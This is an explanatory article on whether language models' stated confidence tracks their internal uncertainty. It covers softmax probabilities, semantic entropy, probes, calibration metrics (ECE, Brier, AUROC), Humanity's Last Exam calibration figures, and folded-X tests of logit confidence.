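# Stated confidence in language models as a sign of internal uncertainty, and when it fails

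## Confidence, uncertainty and how the two are measured

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. It answers questions this way, and when asked how sure it is of an answer, it produces a reply the same way, perhaps "90%" or "fairly certain". This reply is the model's stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbal or verbalized confidence. People want it because models sound as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right, and a reader who cannot check every answer would like to know which ones to check.

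A language model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" as text, by the same process that generates an answer such as "Portugal", and nothing in that process forces the number to be related to whether the answer is right. The number is useful only if the model contains information about how likely it is to answer that particular question correctly, and if that information influences the number.

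Psychologists have long studied metacognition in people, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring from control. Stated confidence belongs to monitoring, which includes judging how likely one is to be right. Control means acting on that judgement, for instance by changing strategy.

### From scores to probabilities

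Models read and write in tokens, pieces of words that often run to three or four characters. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(T_i) = \frac{e^{L(T_i)}}{\sum_j e^{L(T_j)}}$$

Here $L(T_i)$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Only differences between logits matter, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about 7.4 times as probable. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the same question may get different answers on different runs. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called the temperature.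 A lower temperature makes the draws more predictable. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

A language model turns input text into logits through many layers of arithmetic. At every layer and token position, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has computed from the text so far. Much of this information never shows in the next token, and some of it could be about whether the coming answer is likely to be right.

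What the probabilities mean depends on training. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model to predict the next token of existing text, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that this penalty is lowest on average exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So pretraining pushes probabilities towards real frequencies.

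Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, has different objectives. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), this encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer instead of matching the relative frequency of the possible answers. Another is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and usually rewards only correct ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias,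 2026) observes that models rarely express doubt when they have learned only from authoritative internet text.

### One question, four readings

"Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" is one of the test questions in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The answer is Portugal. Imagine a middling model that gets it right, and four ways of finding out how sure it was. (The numbers for this model are invented.)

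The quickest measure is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer it chose. This is easiest to read with fixed options. If the options are A for Portugal, B for Spain, C for Italy and D for Greece, and the logits of the four letters are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the softmax over those four gives A a probability of 0.83. Even with fixed options there are small complications. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) found that "B" and "b" can compete as separate tokens for the same option, so they took the probability of each option's most probable variant and divided it by the sum of those probabilities across the options.

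Confidence is harder to measure in free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. The probability is split among "Portugal", "It's Portugal" and "Fado comes from Portugal", so each can have a low probability even when the model is certain of the country. A false sentence can also look probable because each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

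The second reading comes from asking again. Put the question to the model $M$ times with random drawing switched on, and count the samples that give the same answer as the original one. If there are $m$ of them,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{m}{M}$$

With eight of ten samples for Portugal and two for Spain, agreement is 0.8.

A more refined version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced to deal with the paraphrase problem. Their method samples several answers and then sorts them into clusters by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if a second, smaller language model judges that each implies the other, given the question. The method next adds up the probabilities of all the sentences $s$ in a cluster $c$ and computes the entropy over clusters:

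$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one meaning and grows as it spreads out. Kuhn and his co-authors illustrate the gain with the capital of France. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy treats these as three different answers and comes to 0.94. Merge the two that mean Paris and the figure drops to 0.33, which is closer to the truth about a model that is hardly in doubt.

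When the probabilities are not available, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each cluster. For the imaginary fado model, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, that gives an entropy of 0.50. The real model in their example, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, answered Portugal in every sample shown, so the method rated it as certain. Deciding which answers belong in the same cluster takes judgement. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different clusters and wrongly reported uncertainty. Resampling also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

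The third reading comes from a probe, a small predictor trained on the model's activations while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher collects many questions with known answers, records the activations $h$ for each and notes whether the model was right. Fitting then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ predicts correctness, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.1 for the fado question, the probe estimates a 0.75 probability that the model's answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues apply probes to whole reasoning traces. In the simplest version, they first average the activations over all tokens, because they argue that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains.

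The advantage of a probe over the other signals is that it learns from answers marked right or wrong. But it can also learn to rely on features specific to its training questions. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained as a comparison did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. A successful probe also shows only that the information can be extracted from the model, which may not use it.

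The last method is to ask the model for the chance that its answer is correct. The imaginary model outputs "95%". Researchers word the request in different ways. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 and divides by ten. Kumar and colleagues offer six phrases and score "very certain" as 1.0, "fairly certain" as 0.8 and so on down to 0. Tian and colleagues took the values of such phrases from a survey of 123 people. Asking for stated confidence needs only one extra line of text and works on any chatbot. Resampling also works without access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs. Often only the developer can access logits and activations.

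So a single correct answer has an answer probability of 0.83, an agreement of 0.80, a probe estimate of 0.75 and a stated confidence of 95%. The first three are internal signals, meaning quantities from the model's probabilities, samples or activations that carry information about whether the answer is right. There is no good reason to treat one of them as the model's real uncertainty and the others as approximations to it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three estimators of internal confidence on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The estimators captured different signals and gave different results for how well the models' wording matched their confidence. A claim that a model "misreports its uncertainty" is therefore always a claim about a mismatch with a particular internal signal.

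Most of these methods were developed within about a year. In May 2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) described fine-tuning GPT-3 to write its confidence as text, using its success rate on each type of arithmetic problem as the training label. After training on addition and subtraction, its written confidence had a lower mean squared error than the answer probability on questions with several correct answers (22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms), but a higher one on multiplication and division (15.5 against 10.4). In July 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that Anthropic's largest model at the time, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when it could see lettered options. Options it rated at 80% were right about 80%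 of the time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues also showed a model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to "True", and they trained an extra output to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. That output generalised only partly to new kinds of task. In 2023, Tian and colleagues prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a probability without fine-tuning them, and found that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the frequencies of the models' own sampled answers. The same year, Xiong and colleagues found that five models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, while their accuracy was well below that. The two findings are compatible because a stated number can be better calibrated than a badly distorted probability and still be much too high.

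### Two links, and a way around them

The usefulness of stated confidence depends on two relationships. The model's answers should tend to be right when its internal signal is high, and the confidence it states should rise and fall with that signal.

A model that has absorbed a popular misconception from its training text can give the same wrong answer in every sample, with an answer probability near 1, and state 99% confidence. Its stated confidence accurately reflects its internal confidence, so better reporting would not fix the error. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. By contrast, a model whose sampled answers are split among four countries but which still states 95% confidence fails to tell the user about its internal uncertainty.

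Kumar and colleagues give examples from GPT-4 in which internal confidence and stated certainty disagree. Asked where you would be concerned about finding a cavity, the model chose "teeth" with an internal confidence of 0.69, then rated the answer "very certain". The reverse happened with a question that has no knowable answer, where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. The model chose "school" with an internal confidence of 0.99, then rated its certainty at only 0.20. The low rating was arguably the more sensible of the two, which is a reason not to treat answer probability as the truth that stated confidence should match. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.135 between the two measures across individual questions, which suggests that such disagreement is common.

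A report can also be accurate without using either link. A model could learn that questions about obscure people are often answered wrongly and lower its stated confidence whenever an obscure name appears, regardless of its own state on that question. Lin and colleagues noted early that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own predictor, which might have been learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model could answer it. They compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that the predictions reflected more than general difficulty. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy cannot settle this on its own, because a model that relies on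 such a shortcut and one that reports its own state can produce the same numbers.

Yona and colleagues argue that the link between a model's stated confidence and its internal signal is more promising to repair than the link between that signal and the truth. A model has finite parameters and cannot store every fact, so it will always be unable to distinguish some of its errors from knowledge. Reporting its own state, however, requires only information inside the model. If its internal confidence is 0.6, it only has to output a hedge that fits 0.6, whether or not that is the right probability. Others reply that models may already encode the truth of their answers and that better probes will find it, which would leave more room to improve the link between signal and truth than Yona and colleagues allow. They answer that this would require one representation of truth to cover the whole long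 tail of facts, and they doubt that such a representation exists. However, they write as if a model had a single internal confidence, while the disagreement among estimators suggests that someone must first choose which signal a faithful report should follow.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues define it formally: for a predicted answer $\hat{Y}$, a correct answer $Y$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$, calibration is perfect if

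$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is well calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who study human confidence make the same distinction and call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity".

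Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and an internal signal, whether or not the answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines it separately for each assertion. For example, a reply might flatly call Barack Obama an American politician, then give 1961 as his year of birth and warn that this is only a guess. The reply is faithful if the model's internal confidence is correspondingly high in the first claim and lower in the second. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores this by comparing how decisive each sentence would seem to a human reader with the model's internal confidence. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 when wording and confidence are unrelated. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses "faithfulness" for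 agreement between the expressed confidence and the actual outcome on a single question, which is closer to what others would call accuracy of confidence.

A model can have any one of calibration, discrimination and faithfulness without the other two. A model that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues note, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. It is also unfaithful if its internal signal varies from question to question, because its stated confidence stays the same. A model that is right half the time, and states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong, discriminates perfectly, since anyone who knew this pattern could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But it is badly calibrated, and if its internal signal were 0.9 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, it would be unfaithful too.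 A model that holds misconceptions, gives the same answer to a question in every sample and always reports certainty is faithful, but if half its answers are wrong, it is neither calibrated nor discriminating.

In that second example, the stated numbers differ in size from the internal signal but preserve its order, so whether the report is faithful depends on which of the two matters. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure order and size separately, using a correlation for whether report and signal rise and fall together and a distance for how close their values are. A report that keeps the order but gets the size wrong still gives users most of what they need, provided someone works out how to convert its numbers.

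### The formulas, with an example

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bin. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ and $N$ in all,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

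$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has an intimidating name and a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

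A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right, and it states 60% on the other 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which averages 0.25 over that group. The 60% group averages 0.26, so the Brier score for all 200 answers is 0.255.

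To compute AUROC, we pair each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which gives 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence (90% against 60%) in 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs, and the two are tied in 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60.

Replacing every "90%" in a model's output with "70%" and every "60%" with "50%" changes the stated confidence but not the model's knowledge or answers.

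| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| The same answers, relabelled 70% or 50% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Relabelling removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The last row shows a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. It has the same ECE as the relabelled model but a different Brier score, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. This is one reason some developers use the Brier score as a training reward. The original model has a worse Brier score than the model in the last row because its inflated confidences more than cancelled the value of the information in its two confidence levels.

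Something similar happens with real models. On science exam questions, Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated confidence had about a quarter of the ECE of its answer probability but ranked answers about equally well. The ECE was 0.065 for stated confidence, when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and 0.256 for answer probability, which they estimated from samples. Their measure of ranking, which tracks how accuracy changes as the least confident answers are dropped, was 0.763 for stated confidence and 0.752 for answer probability.

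Small differences in ECE between papers mean very little. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which never cancel, so a bin with few answers can show an error by chance alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that estimators of ECE can be strongly biased and that many variants are in use. For example, Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

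AUROC is easier to compare but hard to interpret. In the work of Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for both their probe and entropy without the clustering. Yona and colleagues put the usual range for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, based mostly on models that are now several generations old. To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also withholds 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss of correct answers is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

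## The curves that confidence is expected to follow

A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal of a plot of accuracy against stated confidence. A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a curve above it means underconfidence. Drawing this curve requires only graded answers and the confidence stated with each, so researchers have the most data for it.

Psychologists and neuroscientists use a second curve, which relates confidence to the strength of the evidence behind a choice. As questions get easier, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. The diagonal includes no such prediction about errors. To test this prediction, an experimenter must be able to control the strength of the evidence.

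### Where current models lie against the diagonal

Most figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. The HLE prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy next to a calibration error, which is the root mean square of the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

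$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

This is a relative of ECE that gives large gaps more weight.

In early December 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points. Scale Labs lists an error for nine of the ten leading models, and the median is 47 points. These errors are large, but when the test came out, models had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%.

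Part of that fall comes from rising accuracy alone. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error of 100 minus its accuracy, so its error shrinks as it answers more questions correctly. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026 for named models. The last column below shows the error each model would have had if it had always stated 100%.

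| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored within four points of a model that is certain of every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini but beat the always-certain model by 20 points. The December leader, with 39 against 45, is closer to Gemini than to Claude on this comparison.

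A low error can also mean very little. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (April 2025) investigated why OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 when its predecessor o1 had 83. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, which gave o3 an error of 36, close to its actual 34. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale, and its accuracy hardly changed from one end to the other. Eight of the nine December leaders have errors of 38 or more, whereas random confidence would give the group errors of roughly 30. This doesn't mean random numbers would serve users better, since inflated numbers may still separate right answers from wrong ones well.

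The first HLE results exaggerated how overconfident models were on ordinary questions because of how the test's questions were chosen. Contributors could submit a question for review only if several frontier models got it wrong or, on multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% on a thousand questions and gets 200 of them wrong. If the test keeps only those 200, the model looks 80 points overconfident. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

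Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because some right answers are marked wrong. According to the encyclopedia article, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The Center for AI Safety has since released a corrected and partly harder version, HLE-Rolling, most recently in September 2026.

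Developers also publish evidence, but much of it concerns something other than confidence. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A model can hallucinate less because it knows more or declines more questions, and still be just as sure of its remaining errors.

On easy questions, models can be underconfident instead. Han and colleagues also ran o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems. It got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of 84%. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although o3 never gave the explanation. Its accuracy barely changed, so the change in prompt removed more than half of the apparent miscalibration.

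### Hard tests, easy tests and noise

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested for this reversal in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using an analysis plan registered in advance. They gave six sets of questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easy for the models.

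Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone, since logic puzzles and science trivia differ in other ways too. The test gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age at which they will die. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability for any guess. For example, a sensible guess for an 80-year-old man is almost certain to be within 20 years, while even the best guess for a newborn is unlikely to be within 1 year.

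At a radius of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. At twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two settings, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

The averages combine two groups of models with very different calibration. The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, guessed about as well as the six ordinary chat models, scoring 54.2% and 52.8% respectively, when the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. But the reasoning models had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. It stated about 80%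 on average more or less regardless of the radius, so its overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, overconfidence grew with difficulty less than a tenth as steeply.

LifeEval, however, tests an unusual kind of confidence. The question itself indicates how difficult it is, and a model that has learned the life tables can calculate the right probability. This differs from detecting its own uncertainty about who wrote a novel. The reasoning models' good results may show mostly that they are good at calculating.

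People show the same tilt, which psychologists have called the hard-easy effect since the 1970s. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and noise alone tilts the curve, even without bias. Michael and colleagues consider this the most parsimonious explanation for people.

To see how, suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on half the questions in a test and an 80% chance on the other half. Its reports are centred on the correct figure, but each one comes out 15 points too high or too low at random. It therefore states 35% or 65% on the hard half and 65% or 95% on the easy half. In each half, average confidence equals accuracy. Now sort the answers by what the model stated:

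| Stated confidence | Where the answers come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | hard half only | 50% |
| 65% | an even mix | 65% |
| 95% | easy half only | 80% |

The calibration curve is too flat. The model is underconfident when it states low confidence and overconfident when it states high confidence, even though its reports are right on average for every kind of question. If it allowed for its own noise, it would state 50% instead of 35% and 80% instead of 95%, and its stated confidence would match its accuracy.

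LifeEval sorts answers by difficulty, so noise of this sort would average out unless it is cut off at 0% or 100%. If reports are equally likely to be 15 points too high or too low, then at a real chance of 5% the model states 20% or, because it can't go lower, 0%. These average 10%. At a real chance of 95%, it states 80% or 100%, which average 90%. Confidence is then too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

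Cruder noise has a bigger effect. A model that stated the real probability 56% of the time, and otherwise a random number averaging 66%, would reproduce both LifeEval averages, 34.2% and 80.5%. But so would a model with no randomness that multiplied the real probability by 0.56 and added 29 points. Two averages are easy to fit, so neither is a serious theory of what the real models do. A user could correct the second model's numbers by relabelling them, but no formula can recover the information lost to the first model's random numbers. The correlations suggest that the reasoning models are closer to the second kind, since 0.94 leaves little room for noise. The chat models' correlations left plenty of room for either noise or reports that hardly vary.

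Michael and colleagues think noise is only part of the explanation. They attribute some of the 9-point average overconfidence to tests that were hard enough to produce it, and some to relevant facts that a model lacks without any sign that it lacks them. Still, a flat calibration curve alone is weak evidence that something has pushed a model's reports up or down.

### Confidence and the strength of evidence

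The second curve starts from noise. Imagine a choice between two options, and let $\Delta$ be the strength of the evidence for the first one. It is positive when the first option is right, negative when the second is right, and close to zero when there is little to separate them. Whoever makes the choice has access only to a noisy version of the evidence:

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

Let the noise $\varepsilon$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sign of $d$ gives the choice, and the distance of $d$ from zero, $|d|$, gives the confidence.

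The reason that $|d|$ can serve as confidence is Bayes' theorem. Suppose the evidence has a known strength $|\Delta|$ and is equally likely to favour either option. Comparing how probable the observed $d$ is in the two cases gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|\Delta||d|}}$$

With $|\Delta| = 0.5$, the chance of being right is 62% when $d$ is 0.5 and 88% when $d$ is 2. If the strength varies from question to question and is unknown, the formula changes, but the probability still rises with $|d|$ and depends on nothing else the chooser observes. Neuroscientists call this probability statistical decision confidence.

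Now fix $\Delta$ at some positive value, so that the choice is right whenever $d$ is above zero. With $\varphi$ for the height of the normal curve and $\Phi$ for the area to its left, accuracy is $\Phi(\Delta)$ and the average confidence on right and wrong answers is

$$E\bigl[|d| \mid \text{right}\bigr] = \Delta + \frac{\varphi(\Delta)}{\Phi(\Delta)}, \qquad E\bigl[|d| \mid \text{wrong}\bigr] = \frac{\varphi(\Delta)}{1 - \Phi(\Delta)} - \Delta$$

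| Evidence Δ | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

With no evidence, every answer is a guess, so confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. As the evidence grows, confidence rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. At $\Delta = 2$, an error happens only when the noise is below −2. Noise that extreme is rare, and noise far below −2 is much rarer still, so most errors end up just on the wrong side of zero, where confidence is low. If the horizontal axis includes negative values of $\Delta$, the lines for right and wrong answers cross in an X. Folding the plot at zero leaves two lines that start together and spread apart, which is why the pattern is called a "folded X".

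If errors come from noise of this kind, a model should be less confident in its mistakes on easy questions than in its mistakes on hard ones. If it gets easy questions wrong with high confidence, those mistakes must have another cause.

### A test on answer scores

In July 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues tested whether language models follow this curve in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They measured confidence as the difference between the logits of the two possible answers (LD), rather than asking the models how confident they were. With two options, the softmax turns that difference directly into the answer probability, $1/(1+e^{-|LD|})$. Their results therefore concern an internal signal and are not direct evidence about stated confidence.

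The experimenters tested four models that accept images: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3. Three of the tasks were simple visual comparisons of the sort psychologists give to people and animals. The model had to say which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. In each of these tasks, they could set $\Delta$ exactly.

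These models have no internal noise, so they compute the same logits for the same image every time. To supply the missing variation, Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each level of $\Delta$, with fresh random patterns or small shifts in position. These irrelevant details change the logits slightly and serve as $\varepsilon$.

The theory makes four predictions. As $\Delta$ increases, the model should choose the first option more often and LD should increase. Many scores would satisfy these two predictions, including ones with no special connection to the chance of being right. The third, stricter prediction is that among images with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger $|LD|$ should be right more often. The fourth is the folded X.

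Qwen 2.5 7B met all four expectations on all three visual tasks. In the contrast task, $|LD|$ separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.864 for the true strength of the evidence, so the model's own scores predicted its errors better than the actual difficulty of the images did. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern on contrast and shape. On circle size it performed barely above chance because it strongly preferred one answer, and Kumaran and colleagues left that task out.

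The table gives the slopes of $|LD|$ against the strength of evidence for some of the combinations. The units of both logits and evidence differ between rows, so only the signs of the slopes are comparable.

| Model and task | Slope when right | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | +48.7 | flat |
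| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, city populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |

Gemma 3 on contrast was the only exception among these simple tasks. Once a reasoning model has written down its answer, the logits assign near certainty to it, so for Gemini Flash 3 the experimenters had to cut the written reasoning off at 90% of its length and ask for an answer.

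The last two rows come from a memory task and matter most for ordinary use. The models had to say which of two cities has more people, with $\Delta$ defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the populations. Qwen got only 61.8% right, and the true ratio predicted its individual choices poorly, since what a model recalls about a city varies for reasons that have little to do with the city's size. The folded X still appeared, meaning that the errors in which the models most strongly favored the wrong city tended to involve cities of similar size.

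Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Qwen's later behaviour followed the signal. They showed it one of its contrast answers and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the whole set. On 91.6% of trials, its decision matched a simple rule of withholding the answers with the lowest $|LD|$.

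Kumaran and colleagues call this policy near-optimal, but that is true only of the order in which Qwen withheld answers. Its cut-off was too strict. The withheld answers were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% in the instruction, so following the instruction literally would have meant giving nearly all of them. The experimenters chose the wording by trial and error, because the model answered almost everything under laxer prompts and almost nothing under stricter ones. The number in the prompt therefore seems to have made Qwen more cautious in general, without setting a precise threshold.

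### Where the pattern breaks down

The folded X disappeared in a harder visual task. CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects, with questions such as whether two groups contain the same number or whether an object of a given kind is present. Kumaran and colleagues blurred the images to make them harder and tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 3. Answers with a larger $|LD|$ were still more likely to be right, and predicting correctness from both $|LD|$ and the amount of blur, rather than blur alone, improved the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. As the images got clearer, $|LD|$ rose on right answers. On wrong answers it stayed about flat in three of the four combinations of model and task, and it rose in Qwen's counting, so Qwen favoured its wrong counts more strongly when the images were clearer.

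They don't count this as a failure of the theory. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it isn't the $\Delta$ of the equation, and nobody knows which quantity is. A model may also use evidence that the experimenter didn't intend. Their example is a memory test in which a model must say which of two items it has met more often during the experiment. If the model can't separate that from how familiar the items were beforehand, its confidence may be sensible given its evidence and still fail to trace the X.

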